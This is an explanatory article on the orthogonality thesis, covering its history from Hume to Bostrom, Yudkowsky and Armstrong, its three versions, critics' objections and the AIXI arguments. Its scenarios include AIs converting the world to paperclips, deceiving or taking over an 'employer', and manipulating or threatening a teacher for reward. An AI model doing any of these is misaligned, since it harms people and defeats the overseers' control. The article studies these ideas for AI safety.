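# The orthogonality thesis: whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence or any kind of experience

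## Goals, intelligence and experience: the terms and the history

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence that wants nothing for its own sake except as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers often use it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly the claim that almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles. A point on a graph can move along one axis without changing its position on the other.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), but he had already used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). There he imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake when designing the goals of a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one. Their machine starts turning the Earth, and then growing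 stretches of space, into paperclip factories.

### One agent and its parts

A machine whose *final goal* is to make paperclips pursues them for their own sake, not as a means to something further. It will also need steel, electricity and some knowledge of metallurgy, but getting these is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because it helps to make paperclips. An agent has no reason to keep an instrumental goal that has stopped helping. Stuart Armstrong remarks in *General Purpose Intelligence* that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once that no longer served its purpose. An instrumental goal also need not come with any urge. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but Bostrom points out that nobody would normally say they have a "drive" to do it.

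*Intelligence* here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word and keeps "intelligence" only because it is so well established. The definition excludes wisdom, moral insight and good sense about what to want. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about what he will feel on a Tuesday until that day arrives. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still predict and plan superbly, which is enough to make him intelligent in this narrow sense.

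A *utility function* puts an agent's preferences into numbers. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximizer the simplest rule is to count: U(o) is the number of paperclips in outcome o. An agent seldom knows exactly what its actions will lead to, so on the classical picture it weights each outcome by its probability and picks the plan with the highest expected utility:

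EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here π is a plan, P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows that plan, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose one plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, while another has a 10% chance of yielding 20,000 and otherwise yields none. The second plan's expected yield is 2,000 paperclips, so the maximizer chooses it.

P represents the agent's beliefs about the world, and U represents what it wants. The agent uses intelligence, in the narrow sense, to estimate P well and search widely among the plans. Replacing U with a different rule, such as the number of grains of sand counted on the Philippine island of Boracay (another of Bostrom's examples), changes how the same procedure ranks the plans.

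The formula is a model, and many agents do not fit it neatly. Armstrong lists neural networks and human beings among the designs that are not built around a utility function. For these he uses an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

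None of these terms refers to feeling. *Experience* is what it is like to be in some state. Sensations such as the taste of salt or the sting of a cut are experiences, and so are moods. *Valence* is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. A toothache has negative valence, a warm bath has positive valence, and the sight of a grey wall has hardly any. The distinction between wanting and feeling can seem pedantic because the two are so closely linked in people. Anyone who wants coffee, for example, usually expects to enjoy it. The description of the paperclip maximizer neither includes nor rules out a feeling of satisfaction at each new clip, though it is easy to imagine one.

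### Hume on reason and desire

The best-known form of the distinction between what an agent believes and what it wants comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume held that belief alone does not move anyone to act. A woman who believes that the kettle is boiling will do nothing about it unless she also wants something, such as to make tea or to save the kettle. She can use reason to learn facts and causes, and so to find the means to an end she already has, but not to choose the end.

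Hume wrote that he would not be going against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He said the same of a selfless choice, accepting his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease. He allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. A man who knows exactly what the world and a scratch are, and still prefers to save his finger, has made neither mistake.

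In a later passage of the *Treatise*, Hume noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, applies this distinction to the paperclip maximizer. On his account, the machine needs to answer only two questions, both factual: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce a great many. It can therefore take a person apart for the atoms without answering any question about the worth of a human life.

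Bostrom and Armstrong both acknowledge Hume's influence but distinguish the thesis from his view. Bostrom thinks Hume's account would support the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Armstrong calls the thesis analogous to Hume's view but narrower, because it uses the thinner notions of intelligence and final goals in place of "reason" and "morality".

### From "supermorality" to a named thesis

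Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who became one of the thesis's chief advocates, originally disagreed with it, as he described in a series of blog posts in 2008. In one of them, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that as a teenager he had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking hard. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he dismissed the objection as denial. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it.

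By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument, which he reconstructs with some pain in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Suppose life has no meaning, so that every outcome has a utility of zero. Then no action is better than any other, and that possibility adds zero to the expected utility of every plan. One may therefore act as if life has a meaning. People have argued for millennia about what the meaning is without settling it, so the sensible course is to build something clever enough to find out. If someone objected that the machine could wipe out humanity, the young Yudkowsky would reply that either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do, in which case building the machine cannot be wrong.

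In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) finds many flaws in his earlier argument. He had treated utility as an absolute quantity of worth, though the argument would work equally well with every outcome set at 100. He had also thought of "should" as pure compulsion, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He attributes the flaw to his unexamined assumption that an argument able to compel every possible mind is the same thing as what people mean by "right".

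Yudkowsky wrote down these memories a decade later, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. Surviving messages from a mailing list of the time support his main point and show that Bostrom already held the opposing view. In December 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wrote that he was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. He thought a clever enough being might well recognise good and bad but might not be moved to act on that knowledge, so its makers should build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that any values people wrote in by hand would contain errors, which might grow, so programmers should build an AI to seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of them.

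Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what humans mean by their moral words, but someone would also have to give it the desire to act accordingly. He added that even if it were slightly immoral to give special weight to human survival, he would still do so, "simply because we want to survive".

The following month, in a message on "Subjective Morality", Yudkowsky (1999) based his position on the view that morality is real independently of any observer, that nobody yet knows what it is, and that it will probably turn out to be as unintuitive as quantum physics. His letters are more hedged than his later account of them, though. In the 1998 exchange he only hoped that an AI's development would converge on the right answers, and he conceded that if superintelligences were not bound by morality "we have a REAL problem". In February 1999, under the heading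 "Posthuman mind control", he even set objective morality aside and argued that an AI needs no initial goals. He said it might come to believe in an objective morality, a subjective one, or whatever its programmers told it, depending on its design and knowledge.

By his own account, Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. This looked like a minor gap. He was thinking particularly of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute where Yudkowsky worked (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and would presumably want to go on living either way. As a courtesy to such people, Yudkowsky tried to specify a fallback morality, which forced him to ask for the first time how anyone would write a morality into a machine. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky,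 2008) describes how slowly he gave way after that. "Friendly AI", his term for AI that its makers design to be benevolent, began as a contingency plan for an unlikely case, which let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%.

Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he finally changed his mind while trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced the future into certain outcomes without being a mind. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this third case led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that confines the future to a small part of what is possible. He now saw a mind as a model linking actions to outcomes, plus a utility function over those outcomes, and he thought that replacing the function would make the mind steer toward different outcomes. He became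 sure that a superintelligence could fill its future with paperclips, which he had previously been unsure about. He also came to believe that his own 1997 design would have destroyed humanity for nothing. As far as he could reconstruct it, that machine would have converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) objects to the question of what AIs will do. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, he argues, but "AI" covers every other kind of mind, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Because the space of possible minds is so large, he advises against claiming that all minds do something or that none do.

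Bostrom named the idea in a 2012 paper that introduced it to the academic literature. He described intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He also listed some exceptions, such as that a very simple system might not have room for very complicated goals. He paired the thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence.

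The following year Armstrong, who like Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a defence of a narrower version. He set aside the dispute over moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and asked what goals people could in fact put into a machine. He admitted that someone who rejects moral realism might find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defended it because he kept meeting the opposite opinion. András Kornai, for example, had proposed that work on the morality of AI start from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents or else contradict themselves. Others expected AIs that began under some mild constraints to drift towards particular moral systems.

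In 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine becomes benevolent merely by becoming intelligent. The thesis was meant to answer that question, and its defenders answer no. In Armstrong's version, an AI's high intelligence is no reason to presume that it is moral, and people will have to find out its goals directly. Yudkowsky concludes that people can build a nice AI, but that they can also try and fail, in which case the machine will not "automatically decide to be nice instead".

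### Whether feeling varies as freely as goals

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* records that in 1997 the young Yudkowsky also suspected that the mysteries of morality and consciousness were linked. The felt quality of pleasure seemed to him one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself, so perhaps nobody could understand what is right before understanding what experience is. He later gave up this line of thought as an attempt to explain one confusion with another. But even someone who agrees with him about goals can still ask whether feeling varies as freely as goals are said to. Could a paperclip maximizer enjoy its work, or suffer at every clip and carry on regardless? Could it have experiences with no human counterpart, or none at all?

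Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses the harm that machines might do to people separately from the moral status of the machines themselves. The orthogonality thesis is about which outcomes an agent works towards and how well it does so, not whether the agent feels anything. Someone could accept that any goal can go with any level of intelligence but hold that a given goal allows only certain feelings, or reject the first claim but hold that any feelings can go with any goal.

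## Three claims that share one name

Bostrom hedged the thesis when he named it in 2012. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are axes along which "possible agents can freely vary", and that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". People now use the name for at least three different claims, including a fairly modest one and a forecast about what AI developers will build.

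"In principle" here means only that an agent is logically possible. Each point on Bostrom's graph stands for an agent whose description contains no contradiction, even if that agent might need a computer the size of a galaxy. Armstrong distinguishes agents that could exist in theory from agents that people could build. He admits that his arguments do not "prove" the thesis for the second group, though he thinks they make it more likely. For that group he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

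Bostrom applies "more or less" to both goals and levels of intelligence. For goals, the phrase allows for the exceptions he lists just before he states the thesis. Its effect on levels of intelligence is less clear. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noted that it might exclude the very highest levels, but judged from Bostrom's other writing that Bostrom meant to exclude only low ones.

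### Bostrom's exceptions

A simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A thermostat can store a target temperature, but not all of French tax law. The limit also applies to much larger machines. Suppose that 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world completely. That gives 2³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a complete set of preferences ranks all of them. Most such rankings follow no pattern, so no description of them is shorter than the full list. A machine that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could not hold such a list.

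A commenter on Armstrong's draft made the same point in general terms. If a goal is a preference order over states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and any ordinary language can express only a vanishingly small fraction of them. So "more or less any final goal" has to mean something like any goal that someone could write down at manageable length. The commenter suggested that the real claim is "upscalability", meaning that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too.

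Bostrom's next exception is that a goal may have to be integrated with an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's own. Saving the words "protect the rainforest" on a chess computer's hard disk would not make the computer want to protect the rainforest, because the program never uses those words when it chooses a move. Integrating a goal takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A robot that cannot recognise a lie, for example, can hardly have honesty as its goal.

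The remaining exception is a goal that undermines the agent's own intelligence. An intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid, and can rewrite itself, may not stay intelligent for long. The combination is unstable but not contradictory, since such an agent could exist for a moment. Armstrong also doubts that anything with such a wish would have become intelligent in the first place.

Impossible goals are a further exception only if the thesis requires that an agent can make progress on its goal. Yudkowsky's version does, so it excludes goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong thinks an agent can have an impossible goal. It might want to disprove a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic, and would soon realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

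The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that Bostrom's exceptions defeat his basic point, because vast numbers of goals are too complex for vast numbers of possible minds and many other goals would not last. Bostrom had said only that the exceptions should not obscure the point. The post also notes that he called the constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The objection is correct when applied to a graph on which every point is a possible agent. But limits on memory and integration apply mostly to simple agents, and few people worry about a machine with very little intelligence and a very complex goal. The post also accepts that goals could vary much more among possible minds than experience with humans and animals suggests.

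### Armstrong's restricted version

Armstrong states that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and his own version allows for exceptions. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

He defends the claim only for high levels of intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. The complexity condition excludes goals that would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up. The other condition excludes the goal of being less efficient, including indirect versions such as impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient.

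It also excludes a case Armstrong imagines, in which an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is a true statement that a particular system of mathematical reasoning cannot prove, and every consistent system above a certain strength has one. Each time the agent improves, its goal becomes proving the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent being.

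Armstrong also drops the idea that agents can "freely vary". He claims only that agents with the various combinations of intelligence and goals could exist. He makes no claim about what happens to an agent's goals as it becomes more intelligent, so an AI whose goals changed with every upgrade would not be a counterexample.

### What would refute each claim

The possibility claim is that for almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. Yudkowsky calls this the weak form of the thesis. It covers all possible designs, so one design that cannot have a certain goal does not refute it. For instance, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a powerful agent, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to adapt it to want large diamonds in the outside world, but another design might want them.

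A long series of benevolent machines would not refute the possibility claim either. Refuting it would require a proof that no highly intelligent agent could have any of a broad class of simple, achievable goals. The class has to be broad because the claim is about "almost any" goal. In an earlier draft, Armstrong wrote that the thesis would be contradicted if there were "some goals" that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. He changed this to "large categories of goals" in the published paper.

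The no-extra-difficulty claim, Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, is that such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. He imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips for the money, and he claims that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at it. *Orthogonality*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the everyday example of one person who learns carpentry because they need a table and a neighbour who learns it because they enjoy it.

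Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are. A superintelligence making paperclips for pay would need no blind spot and could plan better. This would refute the no-extra-difficulty claim but not the possibility claim, as long as the agent with the blind spot was still highly intelligent. Yudkowsky would also consider the no-extra-difficulty claim refuted if agents with most goals had special difficulty ensuring that they, or the successors they built, kept those goals.

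In the comments on his page, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which any handicap must shrink towards zero as the agents become more sophisticated. He could imagine an agent failing that standard if, for example, it always had to use some of its resources to stop its internal processes from multiplying for their own benefit, while an agent that wanted only to spread would not.

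Christiano then estimated how much a 5% handicap would reduce a project's chance of winning. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. Each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, the handicap is about 0.05, while the typical random gap between the projects is √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. The handicapped project therefore wins about 48% of the time. Christiano called a loss of this kind "regrettable but far from catastrophic". The no-extra-difficulty claim could thus be false by his strict standard but nearly true in practice.

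The likelihood claim is that the agents people build are likely to have goals that are bad for humans. Whether this is true depends on who builds them, what methods they use and how competently they use them. If all the leading developers used a training method that reliably gave their AIs goals compatible with human welfare, the likelihood claim would be false. The other two claims could still be true, because a paperclip maximizer would remain possible and easy to describe even if nobody made one.

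### From possible to likely

The possibility claim does not entail the likelihood claim. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a superintelligence, each with a different goal, and only one is good for people. If developers pick a design at random, they have a 99.9% chance of a bad result. If they can recognise the good design and manage to build it in 95% of attempts, the chance of a bad result is 5%. The possible designs are the same in both cases, so the likelihood claim needs another premise about how developers choose. Evidence for that premise has to come from what selection and training do in practice.

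Armstrong says much the same about real projects. A particular team will use particular methods, probably aimed at a narrow range of goals, so he thinks AI designers can take little more from the thesis than a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In a part of the draft that he left out of the published paper, he defended a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which describes what people should believe while they do not know how anyone will build advanced AI. He expected the range of likely goals to narrow as people learned more, until on the eve of the first AIs the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed". Any goal would still be possible in theory, but the likely ones would be those the designers wanted or those that resulted from specific errors.

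The likelihood claim could also be true if the possibility claim were false. Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI, perhaps those defined in terms of its own sensory data. If so, human-friendly goals might be impossible. He thinks human values are a much more likely exception to the thesis than paperclips, and that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

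### The charge of sliding between claims

Critics say that advocates defend the possibility claim when challenged but rely on the likelihood claim when arguing about danger. Anton Geraschenko (2016) made an early version of this charge in a comment on Yudkowsky's page. He complained that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it, and that they may not notice the switch.

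Geraschenko used the example of an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Advocates had told him that such preferences do not count as goals. He replied that a better understanding of intelligence would probably rule out other goals too. He thought the thesis unlikely if "any goal" means any goal that present knowledge does not exclude, but it is true by definition if the phrase means any goal that a powerful agent can have. Yudkowsky answered that he needs the thesis to hold only for agents without circular preferences, since these could still include both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer. His answer preserves those two examples but does not settle which other goals are possible.

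Later critics have described the pattern as a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone advances a strong claim but retreats to a weaker, more defensible one when challenged. Here the weaker claim is the possibility claim. The stronger ones include the view that an AI has a substantial chance of being hostile, and the bolder view that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship at all, which makes a friendly superintelligence seem very unlikely. The critics partly blame the vocabulary. Many people who work with statistics understand "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", and Armstrong's "extremely little constraint" could mean either that few combinations are impossible or that all of them are about equally likely.

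Defenders reply that the possibility claim was meant only to rebut the belief that intelligence guarantees good goals. A commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* recalls that this belief was surprisingly popular when the thesis appeared. Armstrong says in his draft's opening note that he is writing mainly for philosophers who instinctively assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. He would consider the paper a success if it forced them to argue for this assumption. The *Orthogonality* page likewise presents the thesis as an answer to the intuition that a superintelligence would be too clever to pursue something boring.

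The 1998 exchange between Bostrom and Yudkowsky supports this account of the thesis's purpose. But accepting the reply means conceding much of what the critics argue, because the thesis only removes a reason for confidence from people who were sure that intelligence brings goodness. Anyone who never believed that learns almost nothing from it about the danger. One participant in the discussion of *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* points out that the thesis cannot be used to determine whether the probability of a misaligned AI killing people is close to 1.

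Bostrom anticipated part of the problem in a footnote, where he says that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". This clears him of treating the two as the same, but it answers only part of the charge, because how hard a goal is to install is a different matter from how often developers will end up with a bad one. In the main text he also says that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. That claim bears on likelihood, but he gives no argument for it there.

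Yudkowsky's recent work with Soares is more explicit. The *Orthogonality* page says that the thesis has no bearing on how easy it is to create an AI with a particular goal, and it treats their pessimism about current training methods as a separate point. A companion page, *Instrumental Convergence*, opens with what is possible "in principle" and moves in the next sentence to what can happen "in practice" with current methods. The page distinguishes the two, but a hurried reader could easily take the first sentence as evidence for the second. The charge is therefore a fairer criticism of how people use the thesis in conversation than of its main written defences.

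### The opposite thesis and weaker denials

At the other extreme is the thesis that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same final goals. Yudkowsky calls such claims "inevitablist". One example is that any AI will come to care only about its own survival, whatever its makers intended. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would decide on reflection to value all sapient life. Armstrong calls a slightly looser version Convergence, the claim that every human-designed superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of present human motivations.

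Rejecting the possibility claim doesn't require going that far. Armstrong calls the weakest claim that would contradict it Incompleteness, which says that large categories of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence people could design. Incompleteness could be true even if millions of very different goals remained possible, including making paperclips. Armstrong argues mostly against Convergence, and he concedes that his argument works less well against Incompleteness.

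A person can also accept the possibility claim and still expect AIs to turn out alike. Yudkowsky's page defines "pragmatic inevitability" as the claim that almost every method humans could feasibly use would produce an agent that behaves as if it had one particular goal. Agents with other goals would still be possible, but people would have few or no practical ways to make them.

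## Arguments that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal

The simplest argument for the possibility claim is to describe an agent with an interchangeable goal. Suppose a programmer builds a machine that always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility:

π* = argmax Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

As before, P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under plan π, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. "Argmax" picks the plan with the largest total, and π* is the plan the machine carries out.

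Now suppose the machine runs a workshop with a small clinic attached, and has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | What may happen | Expected paperclips | Expected patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% chance of 200 paperclips, otherwise none; no patients | 100 | 0 |
| B | 60 paperclips and 10 patients for certain | 60 | 10 |
| C | 80% chance of treating 50 patients, otherwise none; no paperclips | 0 | 40 |

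If U counts paperclips, the machine chooses A. If the programmer replaces U with a function that counts treated patients, the machine chooses C. Both cases use the same probabilities and the same procedure for multiplying, adding and comparing.

Neither goal makes the machine choose plan B, nor does any goal that values each treated patient at a fixed number of paperclips. At 2.5 paperclips per patient, A and C both score 100 and B scores 85. The machine chooses C if the rate is higher and A if it is lower. A utility function that isn't a weighted sum can make it choose B, such as one that gives 1 to any outcome with both paperclips and treated patients and 0 to everything else.

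Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true of machines programmed with a utility function, because their makers can substitute any other function. This argument works only if the function is part of the program. Economists also use utility functions to summarise the choices a person already makes, and editing that summary doesn't change the person.

The example also makes planning look easier than it is, because the machine starts with a list of plans and their probabilities. A real agent has to find its own plans in limited time, so it must decide which experiments to run and which questions to think about. Yudkowsky grants that these decisions seem to require some ranking of what matters. He thinks the agent can derive that ranking from its final goal, so a question about magnetism is worth an hour's thought if the answer is likely to lead to enough extra paperclips.

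Christiano doubts that this works equally well at every level of a mind. In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, he suggests that at some level of organisation a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goal, so that nobody could direct generic behaviour at that level towards an arbitrary end. A hospital and a paperclip factory can use the same accounting software, but they could not exchange staff. If minds are similar, replacing U would mean rebuilding part of the planner as well, and complicated goals would cost slightly more to pursue than simple ones. Christiano's suggestion threatens the no-extra-difficulty claim more than the possibility claim, because a mind with a partly rebuilt planner could still be very intelligent. (Some critics go further and doubt that beliefs and goals separate cleanly at all.)

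### AIXI and agents that could exist

For a more general version of the construction, Armstrong turns to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings. It receives observations, such as camera images, and a numerical reward, which might be +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing these signals. In a simpler notation than the one used by Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, it follows the policy π that maximises

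Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

where q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. R(q, π) is the total future reward the agent would collect by following π if q were the true description of its surroundings. The sum covers all the programs that fit everything the agent has observed so far. Shorter programs count for more, so a program of 10 bits has eight times the weight of one of 13 bits. AIXI learns by discarding programs that make wrong predictions.

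Whoever supplies the reward decides what AIXI works towards. Armstrong argues that any goal whose achievement someone can measure has a matching reward signal, which the agent receives when it achieves the goal. AIXI learns and plans in the same way whether it is rewarded for making paperclips or for treating patients.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to examine infinitely many possible environments, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains. Some programs also stop producing predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. Hutter called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that an ordinary program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, though nobody could tell when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that this is false by default and true only of a version that comes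 within a small chosen margin of the maximum expected reward.

Researchers have built rough approximations of AIXI. Hutter describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. That one program learned to pursue several different rewards is a small example of the separation between intelligence and goals that Armstrong needs, though these games are far simpler than any task that would require superintelligence.

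Armstrong uses a thought experiment to extend the argument from AIXI to agents that could exist. In it, a being with AIXI's unlimited computing power and some goal G tries to design an AI that could run in the real world and would serve G as effectively as possible. Armstrong reasons that the being is intelligent enough to succeed, and that the result would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G. The argument holds even though the designer is impossible, because the design would be possible whether or not anyone ever found it.

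A perfect designer would find the most effective real-world agent for each goal, but for some goals even that agent might be rather stupid. People who reject the thesis believe exactly this, and the thought experiment gives them no reason to change their minds. Christiano has a similar reservation. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, but he calls even this "a bit dicey" and notes that it doesn't address efficiency.

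Yudkowsky replies by asking why efficiency should favour some goals over others. He reports that as of early 2017, the latest formal designs for agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential of the size of the statements they considered. (The double exponential 2^(2^n) is already about 10^308 when n is 10.) All the designs left the choice of utility function open. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that researchers can make such designs practical for an agent that protects all sapient life but not for one that makes paperclips, which a critic would have to claim to deny the thesis. His reply is effective against someone who is sure that efficient agents will be benevolent, but it shows only that nobody knows of an obstacle, and the designs he cites were very far from usable.

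AIXI is also a less perfect agent than Armstrong suggests when he calls it the best there is in theory. It is the best by definition on one measure of intelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But what counts as simple depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy as long as the expected reward does not fall too close to zero.

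Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the same is true of every policy. These results make AIXI a weaker standard of intelligence, but they give no reason to favour one goal over another.

A more serious difficulty for Armstrong is that AIXI maximizes reward, and would make paperclips only as a way to get it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. ("Continuous" means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision.) Such an agent could want its cameras to show as many paperclips as possible, without any reward signal. But a convincing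 enough film of paperclips would satisfy it just as well, so even this version does not quite produce an agent that wants paperclips in the outside world.

### What someone could do for money

Yudkowsky's aliens, who pay a million dollars for every paperclip, provide an argument that does not depend on unlimited computing power. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone offered enough money for each paperclip, an intelligent agent could work out how to make a great many.
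2. To do this, the agent would work out how many paperclips different plans would yield and search for a plan with a high yield.
3. The answers do not depend on why the agent wants to know them.
4. Therefore an agent that simply wants paperclips can use the same reasoning without any payment.

Working out how to make paperclips includes working out the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky points out that people paid by aliens to make paperclips would still remember to harvest food and eat, and would do scientific research and cooperate with others when it helped. One might object that a paperclip maximizer would have no curiosity, so it would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind more inquisitive minds. He answers that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the maximizer does. If studying electromagnetism eventually leads to more paperclips, a competent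 maximizer can see that too.

The weakest step is from the third premise to the conclusion. The first premise seems obvious because we know what people can do for money, but people who work for money have other motives too. An engineer may be curious, proud of her work and easily bored by bad ideas, and these motives may help make her a good engineer. An agent that wanted only paperclips could still reach the same answers, but it would have to calculate when to behave as if it had these motives, which might be slower or less reliable. This is another reason to think the argument supports the possibility claim better than the no-extra-difficulty claim.

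Armstrong argues from what people will do under threat or for pay. A person with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task, and the gun does not change how intelligent they are. People will also do extreme things for a salary, such as organising the logistics of a genocide or writing long, emotional press releases they disagree with.

Armstrong proposes a machine with two parts that relate like an employer and an employee. The first part measures progress towards a goal G and rewards or punishes the second. The second is a human-level AI that cares most about its own survival, or about some reward that the first part controls. The first part need not be intelligent, so G can be anything it can measure, and the machine as a whole works towards G.

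But the employee might decide that deceiving or taking over its employer is easier than doing the work. Hutter similarly raises the possibility that a robot with AIXI for a brain would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Armstrong thinks that a humanlike employee would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. He gives no reason to expect this of a mind that is not humanlike.

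### The costs of denying the thesis

Armstrong also argues that denying the thesis has implausible consequences. Anyone who denies it, he says, must believe that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited time, intelligence and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
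- Such a society could not achieve G itself either.
- The same is true of any alien society.
- No course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

To explain why a society might be so motivated, Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being that promises people great rewards if they design the algorithm and threatens to destroy them if they fail. It also promises never to run the algorithm, so nobody has a moral reason to refuse. He finds all seven claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the one about a society that cannot achieve G contradicts everything we know about human nature.

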